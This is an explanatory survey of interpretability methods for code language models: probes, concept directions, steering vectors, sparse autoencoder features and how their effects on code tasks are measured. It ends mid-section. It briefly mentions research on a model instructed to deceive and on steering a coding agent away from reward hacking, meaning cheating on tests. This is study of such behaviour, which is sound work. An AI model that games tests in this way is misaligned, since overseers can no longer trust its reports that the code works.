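# Switching concepts on and off inside language models to measure their effect on code tasks

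## Concepts inside a language model and the question of what they do

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. Much of that text is source code, so these models can also write, complete and revise code, and translate it between programming languages. As a model processes code, it computes long lists of numbers. From these numbers, researchers can often tell whether the code contains comments, whether it is insecure, and whether it is Python or Java. A concept is a property of this kind that people can name and that may be readable from the model's internal numbers.

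Detecting a concept inside a language model does not show how it affects the model's output. To measure that effect, researchers find the pattern of activity associated with the concept, strengthen or suppress it while the model runs, and compare the resulting code. The method comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Code tasks suit it well because a computer can run a program and check the result.

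### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The statement `return price;` might become three tokens: `return`, `price` and `;`. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

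Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that `price` in the last line of a function can pick up something from the line that declared it. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to what is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step,

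$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$. A hidden state is therefore the token's original vector plus every update so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Later layers can read what earlier layers added, and the information stays in the sum unless some layer cancels it.

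This additive design makes the experiments practical. A researcher can add a vector to the residual stream at layer 20, just as the layers do, and every later layer takes the altered sum as its input.

A program of 300 tokens has 300 hidden states at every layer, so a researcher who wants one vector for the whole program has to pick one or combine several. Researchers usually pick the last token's state. In the models discussed here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's state can reflect the entire input. *Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025), a study of how models handle code comments, uses that state for this reason.

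The last token's hidden state can reflect the program before it, but nothing guarantees that the model carries every property of the program to that position. Lucchetti and Guha (2024) explain in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* that this state mostly represents the last token itself in the early layers and becomes a prediction of the next token only in later layers. If the input ends in a closing brace, an early layer may hold little at that position besides the brace.

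### The assumption that concepts are directions

A hidden state with 5,000 entries is a point in a 5,000-dimensional space. Most of the experiments assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that moving the hidden state in that direction strengthens the concept while moving it the opposite way weakens it. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. If $\phi$ is the vector for "contains a comment", then $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the hidden state $h$ expresses that concept, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should shift the model's behaviour accordingly.

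The hypothesis is false as a universal law. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong version, which holds that all concepts are directions. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some place the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak version, which holds that some concepts are directions, still stands but is hard to refute. It also gives researchers little justification for assuming that a particular concept is a direction, because success with one concept in one model does not carry over to another concept or to next year's model. The survey finds that much of the literature presupposes linearity to justify its tools.

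Work on code also relies on linearity. Imani and colleagues adopt it as a working assumption, and *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of all experiments that extract concepts and intervene on them.

Whether a concept looks linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of games of the board game Othello. When researchers used a linear classifier to read the colour of each piece from the model's hidden states, accuracy was only 62 to 75 percent. It rose to 99 percent when they used the same model but classified each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A researcher who had tested only for black or white would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

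### Why reading a concept is not enough

The classifier in the Othello case is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a concept from hidden states. To build one for comments, researchers collect hidden states from programs with and without comments, fit the classifier to some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the procedure, because researchers fit the probe after the model has finished learning and nothing ensures that the model's predictions depend on the information the probe finds.

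A probe can read a concept from a network even when that concept has no effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers and computes three inner values: the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the third input alone. It then multiplies these values by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results to get the output. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the inner values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two inputs from the first inner value without error. But changing that value from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9, because the network multiplies it by zero.

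Large models show a similar but less clean pattern. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They broke the hidden states down into sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separate network learns without labels. Only a few of these features are active on any token. They removed selected groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own output flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. So a probe's direction can mix components that drive the output with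 components that hardly affect it, and the probe's accuracy can't be used to tell them apart.

This ambiguity matters in practice for code. Wendlinger and colleagues found that models often carry an internal signal of a security flaw at the moment they write the flawed code. The rest of the computation may ignore the signal, or the signal may help produce the flaw, and measuring the signal can't distinguish between these possibilities.

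Researchers can test whether a concept affects the code a model writes by changing the concept's signal, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the code changes. It is safer to draw a conclusion from a change than from no change. If the output stays the same, the concept may still matter because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same behaviour by another path. If the output does change, the change can be attributed to the concept only if the intervention altered that concept and little else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates interventions on both requirements, which it calls completeness (the intervention fully changes the property it targets) and selectivity (it leaves other properties alone).

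### What counts as an effect

The causal effect of an intervention on one input is the difference between two runs on that input, one with the intervention and one without. Averaging over many inputs gives the average effect. With $y$ for the score of the output and $T$ for whether the intervention takes place,

$$\text{effect}(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x, do(T{=}1)] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x, do(T{=}0)], \qquad \text{average effect} = \mathbb{E}_x[\text{effect}(x)]$$

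The $do$ means that the experimenter sets $T$ rather than just observing it. This definition comes from the analysis of randomised trials, and *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) applies it to removing a concept direction from hidden states. The definition uses the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ over outputs because models often pick each token partly by chance. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so one run per condition is enough. Imani and colleagues ran two of their three models this way.

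In medicine, nobody can observe a drug's effect on an individual patient, because each patient either took the drug or did not. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, notes that this limitation applies to real-world data in general. A model, however, can run twice from the same starting point, with and without a concept switched on. Experiments that report only averages waste some of this advantage. Suppose a model translates 50 of 100 programs correctly, and 56 with a concept switched on. The average effect is 6 percentage points whether the intervention repaired 6 programs and broke none or repaired 20 and broke 14, but a developer would view those two results quite differently.

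### The tasks and their scores

Take a short Java method:

```java
// Price after the discount, never below zero.
static int finalPrice(int price, int discount) {
    return Math.max(0, price - discount);
}
```

In code completion, the model receives part of a file, often with related code from the same project, and fills in the missing part, which here might be the `return` line. In translation, it rewrites the method in another language, such as Python. In refinement, it revises existing code to address a reviewer's comment, such as "reject negative discounts". In generation from a description, it writes the whole program given only a statement of what the program should do.

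Type prediction is a narrower task in which the model fills in a missing type label. Such labels state what kind of value a variable holds, and programmers can leave them out in Python and TypeScript. Lucchetti and Guha give the example of a function that tests whether `s` reads the same backwards, where the right label for `s` is `str`, a string of text. The prediction succeeds if the program still passes the type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of value.

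Three scores recur. Exact match gives 1 if the output is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. BLEU, originally a score for translations between human languages, measures how much the output overlaps with the reference. Its usual form, BLEU-4, takes the share of single tokens in the output that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, and combines the four shares by a geometric mean, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt passes all the tests for a problem, however the code is worded, averaged over problems. The success rate that Imani and colleagues report for translation is similarly based on running the translated program and comparing what it prints with the expected output.

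The scores can differ widely. Suppose the reference translation of the `return` line into Python is `return max(0, price - discount)`, and the test checks that a price of 10 with a discount of 3 gives 7.

| Output | Exact match | BLEU-4 | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return max(0, price - discount)` | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| `return max(0, price + discount)` | 0 | 0.66 | no |
| `return max(price - discount, 0)` | 0 | 0.00 | yes |

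The second line has one wrong sign and charges the customer 13. It shares 8 of 9 tokens with the reference, 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 triples and 3 of 6 runs of four, which gives a BLEU-4 score of 0.66. The third line is correct but shares no run of four tokens with the reference, so its plain BLEU-4 score is zero (many implementations smooth this to a small positive number). If the three lines were three attempts at one problem, pass@1 for that problem would be two thirds. An intervention that only reorders the arguments of `max` could therefore greatly lower a BLEU score without breaking any program.

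### What deleting a comment cannot show

The obvious way to test whether comments help a model complete code is to ask it for the `return` line of `finalPrice` with and without the comment, and compare the results. Without the comment, the model might write `return price - discount;`, which gives a negative price when the discount exceeds the price. Pass@1 would then fall, which would suggest that comments help.

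But the deletion changed at least two things. The model can no longer use the words "never below zero", and whatever in its hidden states marks this as code with comments is also gone, or at least weaker. That marker could affect the output regardless of what the comment says, because commented code in the training text may differ from uncommented code in style, care or purpose. The fall in the score combines these effects, and further deletions cannot show how much each contributed. Imani and colleagues make this complaint about earlier studies of comments, which edited the input and so could not separate the presence of comments from their meaning or quality.

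An edit can also remove less than it appears to. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) cautions that when researchers delete a person's race from a question, a model may still infer it from the name. Similarly, a method called `nonNegativePrice` would reveal most of what its deleted comment said. The ideal comparison, which *CausaLM* (2020) sets as its target, is with a text that uses every other concept as before, but as if this one had never existed. No edit to the file reliably produces such a text for comments, because deleting the words that make the code commented also deletes the information they carry. Researchers can instead intervene on the model's hidden states. They can leave the comment in the file and shift the hidden states until they resemble those for code without comments, or do the opposite with a file that has no comments.

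## Finding the direction that stands for a concept

To make the hidden states of commented code resemble those of uncommented code, a researcher needs to know which direction to move them. Usually, the researcher defines the concept, collects examples with and without it, runs the model on them while recording hidden states at every layer, computes a direction that separates the two groups, and checks that it still separates them on code not used to compute it.

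Choices at each step can change the result. Two standard formulas applied to the same hidden states can give directions almost 40 degrees apart, and the direction that best detects a concept often differs from the one that most changes the output.

### Concept activation vectors

The procedure comes from work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether a network relies on stripes when it recognises a zebra. They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded the network's activity at one layer for both sets, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector for "striped".

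They then measured how the network's score for "zebra" responds to a tiny move along that vector. If $h$ is the activity at the layer, $f_k(h)$ the score that the rest of the network computes for class $k$, and $v$ the concept activation vector scaled to length 1, the sensitivity for one picture is

$$S(h) = \nabla f_k(h) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra pictures with a positive $S$. A TCAV score near 1 means that more stripiness raises the zebra score for almost every picture.

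The weakness of this recipe is that it always produces a vector and a score, even when the classifier is separating two sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, computing the score each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no bearing on the class. They also halve the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. A vector that changes direction with every retraining will usually fail this test.

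The test guards against meaningless vectors, but it covers only infinitesimal moves along them. Experiments on code make large moves, and a network's response to a large move may not be proportional to its response to a small one. Researchers who study code also mostly replace the random examples with contrast pairs, two inputs meant to differ only in the concept. They do this because files with comments, for example, may come from older or better-kept projects than a random selection of files.

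### Building the pairs

When a script can delete an element from a file, the pair can be the same file with and without that element. Imani and colleagues took 69,610 records with comments from the Java files of the ten most-starred Apache repositories and made a second version of each with the comments stripped out. They repeated this for three types of comment, removing only that type each time: Javadocs (blocks that document a class or method), single-line comments, and runs of consecutive single-line comments. Stripping comments also shortens the file, so even these pairs differ in more than one way.

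A script cannot delete insecurity from code, since a flaw may be a missing check or a weak hash function. Wendlinger and colleagues started from a public dataset with over 400 pairs of vulnerable and corrected snippets for each programming language. They put both snippets of a pair into one prompt as answers (A) and (B) to a question, appended one letter as the model's choice, and recorded the hidden states. They then repeated this with the other letter, so the two runs differed in only one token. They placed the secure snippet under (A) in about half the prompts so that the direction would not capture the letter instead of the concept. The resulting direction describes the state of a model that has just picked the secure answer, and it is a further assumption that the same direction matters while the model writes code.

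The two halves of a pair can also differ in whether the model's prediction is correct. Lucchetti and Guha began with programs for which the model correctly predicts a missing type label. They renamed variables, renamed types or removed other type labels, none of which alters what the program does, until the prediction was wrong. If it never was, they discarded the program. In one pair, renaming the variable `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a made-up type. Several edits can add up to a large difference in the text, and the mean edit distance between the two halves was 74 for Python and 327 for TypeScript. They also limited each type to 25 examples per dataset, because a few built-in types would otherwise have dominated the average.

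The loosest design sorts solutions by whether they pass tests. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, had Google's Gemma-2-2b attempt the problems in MBPP, a benchmark of 1,000 short Python exercises with three tests each. Solutions that passed all three tests went into one group and the rest into the other. The two groups contain solutions to different problems, so they aren't strictly pairs, and a direction that separates them may partly reflect the problems' difficulty or topic.

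### Recording the hidden states

Tahimic and Cheng recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so their direction can reflect only how an attempt is likely to go. Lucchetti and Guha also used the last token of the prompt, a special marker after which the model fills in the type. Imani and colleagues used the last token of the code.

Researchers usually choose a layer by trying all of them. Imani and colleagues trained a separate classifier at each of their models' 64 layers. Wendlinger and colleagues compared layers 5, 15 and 25 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the hidden states for secure and insecure answers separate clearly only at layer 15. They looked for the separation along principal components, the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first principal component followed the letter of the answer, and security appeared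 only in the second. So the largest difference among recorded hidden states may be an artefact of the prompt format, even when half the prompts have the letters swapped.

### Probe weights and the difference of means

With two groups of hidden states in hand, the researcher can train a probe or subtract averages. A logistic probe computes the probability that a hidden state $h$ comes from code with the concept:

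$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $P$ is close to 1 for hidden states from one group and close to 0 for those from the other. Imani and colleagues scale $w$ to length 1 and use the result as the concept activation vector.

The difference of means needs no training. If $H_+$ holds the $n_+$ hidden states with the concept and $H_-$ the $n_-$ without it, the direction is

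$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{h \in H_+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{h \in H_-} h$$

Wendlinger and colleagues and Lucchetti and Guha use versions of this formula.

The probe's weights point in the direction along which the two groups overlap least. The difference of means points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, regardless of how widely the groups spread along that direction. The two directions differ when the entries of the hidden state vary together, even if there are only two entries.

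Suppose that adding comments raises the first entry by 1 on average and leaves the average of the second unchanged. Within each group, both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the length of the file. The mean difference is $(1, 0)$. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the best linear classifier multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

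$$w \;\propto\; \Sigma^{-1} v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

This vector points about 39 degrees away from the mean difference. Its negative weight on the second entry helps detection because that entry carries information about length, and subtracting it removes much of the noise that length adds to the first entry. With groups of equal size, the classifier gets 80 percent of cases right, compared with 69 percent for the mean difference.

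The negative weight is a problem for an intervention. Adding a positive multiple of $(1, -0.8)$ to a hidden state lowers the second entry, which real comments don't change on average. The later layers would then process the file as if it were both commented and shorter. If the output changed, nobody could tell which of the two differences caused it.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers met this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call a classifier's weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. In one example, two sensors record brain activity under two conditions, but only the first sensor responds to the condition. The optimal classifier still gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation with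 the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92. The researchers warn that a surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place. Someone building a brain-computer interface doesn't need to locate the function, so they can use whatever reads the signal best.

They also show how to convert one into the other. For a single filter, multiplying the covariance matrix of the data by the filter gives the pattern, up to scale. In the example with comments, $\Sigma$ times $(1, -0.8)$ is $(0.36, 0)$, which points along the mean difference again. (The full covariance matrix of the data also includes the gap between the groups, but that changes only the length of the result.)

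Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this distinction to concept activation vectors. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could compute the true change in the network's activity and compare it with both kinds of vector. The pattern, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference of means, was closer to the true change at all 13 layers they tested, although the filter was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The argument rests on linear algebra, so it applies equally to hidden states computed from code, even though their networks classify images.

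In a language model, the angle between the two directions depends on the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic weights with mean differences by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, so the choice of formula hardly matters. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlap more. A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of 37 degrees, close to the angle in the example with comments.

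### Which direction steers better

The most careful comparison so far is by Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They built a continuous family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \;\propto\; (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups, $I$ the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a number the researcher sets. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction like that of the best classifier, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They tried 13 values and the mean difference itself in three models, each with between 8 and 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for positive sentiment. They compared directions at equal side effect, meaning that each push changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Without this condition, a direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

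They measured detection by AUROC, which is how often a random example containing the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Detection peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 when $\lambda$ was near the average variance of a hidden-state entry, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering peaked closer to the mean difference than detection did in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the direction that detected the concept best moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as far as the mean difference did.

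For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better. That advantage shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text to find the direction and to steer.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, reports the opposite result. The mean difference gave the strongest linear separation but reached a steering score of only 0.156, and it also produced refusals and repetition. An average of four logistic probes, each trained on a different conflict, reached 0.530, and no single probe accounted for the gain. One possible explanation is that averaging cancels what is specific to each conflict and keeps what they share.

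The mean difference is therefore a sensible default for steering, though a researcher should still test alternatives. This is somewhat relevant to the work on comments, which steers along probe weights. However, Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions by formula, and a logistic probe trained on a few hundred examples with thousands of entries each can give a different direction, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for Java comments.

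### Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made list of directions. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$a(h) = \mathrm{act}(h W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx a(h) W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathrm{act}$ sets small values to zero, and row $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $j$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the encoder corresponds to a filter and the decoder to a pattern, so the decoder's rows are the natural choice for steering.

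The remaining problem is to find the right row among thousands. Tahimic and Cheng first discarded every feature that was active on more than 2 percent of a sample of general text. They scored the others in two ways. To find features that predict whether a solution will pass, they used a t-statistic,

$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_j^{+})^2/N^{+} + (\sigma_j^{-})^2/N^{-}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's strength when it is active, $N$ is the number of solutions, and the signs stand for passing and failing. To find features for steering, they used a separation score,

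$$s_j = f_j^{+} - f_j^{-}$$

where $f$ is the share of solutions on which the feature is active at all. Reversing the subtraction in either formula gives the features that mark failing code.

The scores can favour entirely different features. Take 100 passing and 100 failing solutions and two invented features, both with a standard deviation of 2:

| | Active on passing / failing | Mean strength when active, passing / failing | t-statistic | Separation score |
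|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 60% / 60% | 5 / 3 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Feature B | 40% / 18% | 4 / 4 | 0 | 0.22 |

Feature A varies in strength like a dial, while feature B is either on or off like a switch. Tahimic and Cheng reasoned that a switch is better for steering because it should not affect the other group. But the best switch they found for passing code had a separation score of only 0.221, which means it was active on 22 percentage points more of the passing solutions than of the failing ones. It is therefore far from exclusive to correct code.

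### What a feature's label describes

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder feature after the texts on which it is most active, but strengthening the feature may not produce more of what the name describes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires on statements such as a chatbot's reminder that it is only an AI. The unaltered model produced such disclaimers in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the disclaimers became rarer, and at the highest setting they disappeared. At half that setting, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The effect was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where suppressing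 a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen review earlier work which found that a feature that responds clearly to a concept in the input rarely has a clear effect on the output. Tahimic and Cheng saw this in code when they used separation scores to choose a feature that indicated failing solutions. Strengthening that feature made the model repeat the digit 8.

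This helps to explain why sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. When AxBench, a benchmark of how well a method steers a model towards a given concept, came out in 2025, autoencoder features did worse on it than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results from existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 by choosing the features differently. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. They dropped features that had little measured influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. The features then beat the simple baselines and came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting the model to include the concept still worked better.

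So sparse autoencoder features can beat simpler directions when labelled data guides the choice and someone has checked that the feature affects the output. But keeping the 50 best matches favours concepts that happen to have a good feature, and an autoencoder may have none for a particular concept, such as "this code contains a comment". The difference of means can be computed for any concept with labelled examples, which are needed to choose a feature anyway.

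### Testing on code the direction has not seen

A probe on hidden states with 5,000 entries has 5,000 weights, so it can almost always fit 30 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the hidden states encode the concept. Imani and colleagues kept a fixed test set for each concept and varied only the number of training examples. With 15 training pairs, the median test accuracy across layers was already above 90 percent for all three models, which a probe can't achieve unless the hidden states contain information about the labels.

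The test examples also have to differ enough from the examples used to build the steering vector. Lucchetti and Guha took their held-out prompts from different source programs. A random split of files is a weaker test, because two files from the same project can share authors, conventions and copied code.

Selecting among many features needs even more care, because the highest score can be large by chance. Gemma-2-2b has 26 layers, and its autoencoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so Tahimic and Cheng were choosing from roughly 400,000 candidates. If all of them were useless and their t-statistics behaved like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest would typically be about 4.7. The selected features scored 5.1 for passing code and 5.7 for failing code, which is much weaker evidence than the same scores would be for a single feature chosen in advance. The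 formula as written also inflates the scores of rare features, since $N$ includes solutions on which the feature was inactive. Tahimic and Cheng did set aside half of the problems for later stages, and their reported AUROC of about 0.6 for prediction suggests a weak signal.

One way to guard against chance differences is to shuffle the labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen divided their samples into groups at random 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference that any feature showed between the groups. A real candidate should show a larger difference than these random groupings produce.

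A stable direction may still mix the intended concept with something else. Wendlinger and colleagues found that their security direction barely changed after the first 50 pairs, so a small dataset is enough to estimate it. But if the secure snippets in a dataset were also consistently longer, a direction that mixed security with length would stabilize just as quickly.

### When a concept is readable but steering fails

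Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the concept, just as the small network didn't use the inner value it multiplied by zero. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Or it may have learned from its labels to compute the concept from other information in the hidden states.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, found a way to test for the last of these. They studied a small model trained on programs in a toy language that moves a robot around a grid, and used a probe to read the robot's situation midway through a program. For comparison, they trained a second probe on the situations that would arise if the commands had different meanings, which the model never encountered in training. If these alternative meanings are at least as easy for a probe to learn, higher accuracy on the true meanings must be due to the model.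 Accuracy was higher on the true meanings, which shows that the model represents the robot's situation. However, the comparison does not test whether the model relies on that representation when predicting the next command.

A probe can detect a concept accurately even when steering corrects few of the model's errors. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention. The model flagged only 65 of the 144 (45 percent), although a linear probe on its hidden states separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. The best steering vector corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but spoiled 4 of the 65 that the model had caught. Strengthening the 20 sparse autoencoder features most associated with urgent cases corrected none and spoiled none, even at twice their normal strength.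 In a second model, which has named medical concepts built into its architecture, adjusting the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed cases, while adjusting random ones corrected 26.

Basu and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish urgent from harmless cases almost perfectly using a model's hidden states, but the methods they tested did not turn this into a working correction. They conclude that steering hidden states may have fundamental limits, which goes further than their data support. The probe may have relied partly on writing style, because a single physician had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only who had written the text would already reach an AUROC of 0.83. The steering vector also differed from the probe's direction. It ran from the average hidden state of missed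 urgent cases to that of detected ones, and its cosine similarity with the direction separating urgent from harmless cases was 0.50. The experiment did not test every direction in the hidden states, so others might still work.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction for whether the model's answer will be correct, a concept closer to code. These included the weights of a probe, the difference of means, and an adapter trained by trial and error to raise the success rate. The interventions changed the outputs, but none consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions. The adapter's reward improved during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. Correctness may be an especially hard target, because pushing a model towards "this will be correct" won't give it knowledge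 it lacks.

Using a difference of means instead of a probe doesn't avoid the problem either. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. *COMPASS* (2026), a study of steering on mathematical questions, points out that a difference of means exists for every head, whether or not the head's output affects the answer. Its method therefore estimates how much each head's contribution would shift the scores of the possible next tokens, and intervenes only on heads whose contribution would shift them in the desired direction. This improved accuracy on short-answer mathematics benchmarks in three models.

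## Switching a concept on and off during a run

Researchers can change $v^\top h$, the position of a hidden state $h$ along a concept direction $v$ scaled to length 1, in several ways. Some methods move every hidden state by the same amount, and others move each one by an amount that depends on its current position.

### Adding a multiple of the direction

Plain steering adds the same vector everywhere:

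$$h \leftarrow h + s\,v$$

A positive $s$ strengthens the concept and a negative $s$ weakens it. Wendlinger and colleagues multiply the unnormalized difference of means by a weight $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, a hidden state at the average for insecure code moves exactly to the average for secure code. Tahimic and Cheng add a multiple of a sparse autoencoder's decoder row in the same way.

The uniform shift can overshoot. Suppose files with comments lie between 4 and 8 along the direction, and files without comments lie between −2 and 2. Subtracting 6 moves the commented files into the uncommented range, but it also moves the uncommented files to between −8 and −4, where no real files lie.

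Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, avoid this with a cap. They steer a coding agent away from reward hacking, which here means cheating on the tests instead of solving the task. The cap acts only on hidden states that lie beyond a threshold $\tau$, and a floor does the reverse:

$$\text{cap: } h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\, v^\top h - \tau)\,v \qquad \text{floor: } h \leftarrow h + \max(0,\, \tau - v^\top h)\,v$$

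### Moving to a target probability

Imani and colleagues choose the size of the shift by asking what a linear probe should report afterwards. The probe turns the score $w^\top h + b$ into a probability, and the inverse of that step is the logit, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. After a shift of $\varepsilon$ along $v = w/|w|$, the score is $w^\top h + \varepsilon|w| + b$, because $w^\top v = |w|$. Setting this equal to $\text{logit}(p)$ and solving gives

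$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{logit}(p) - w^\top h - b}{|w|}$$

Suppose a probe has $|w| = 2$ and a hidden state has a score of 3, which is a probability of 0.95. Imani and colleagues use a target of 0.01 for deactivation, and $\text{logit}(0.01) = -4.60$, so the shift is $(-4.60 - 3)/2 = -3.80$. If the score were 6, a probability of 0.998, the shift would be −5.30. The second hidden state has to move 40 percent further, although the two probabilities are almost the same.

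The length of $w$ matters just as much. With $|w| = 0.5$ and a score of 3, reaching the same target requires a shift of −15.2. That length depends partly on how strongly the probe's training penalises large weights, so a software setting can change the size of the shift.

Imani and colleagues leave a hidden state alone if it is already past the target. Their deactivation is therefore a cap at $\tau = (\text{logit}(p) - b)/|w|$, and their activation, with a target of 0.99, is a floor. The shift is the shortest that reaches the target, since no other direction changes the probe's score faster. It may still be unnatural, because a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the change that real comments cause.

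### Projecting the direction out

Projection removes whatever lies along the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

Afterwards $v^\top h$ is zero for every input. A researcher can also make the change permanent by editing the model's weights. In the notation of Tahimic and Cheng, where hidden states are rows and $d$ is a row vector of length 1, every matrix that writes to the residual stream becomes

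$$W_{\text{out}} \leftarrow W_{\text{out}} - W_{\text{out}}\,d^\top d$$

From then on, no layer can write anything along $d$ at any token. The edited model needs no extra computation while it runs, but the researcher can no longer restrict the change to certain tokens or turn it down halfway.

### Setting a sparse autoencoder feature

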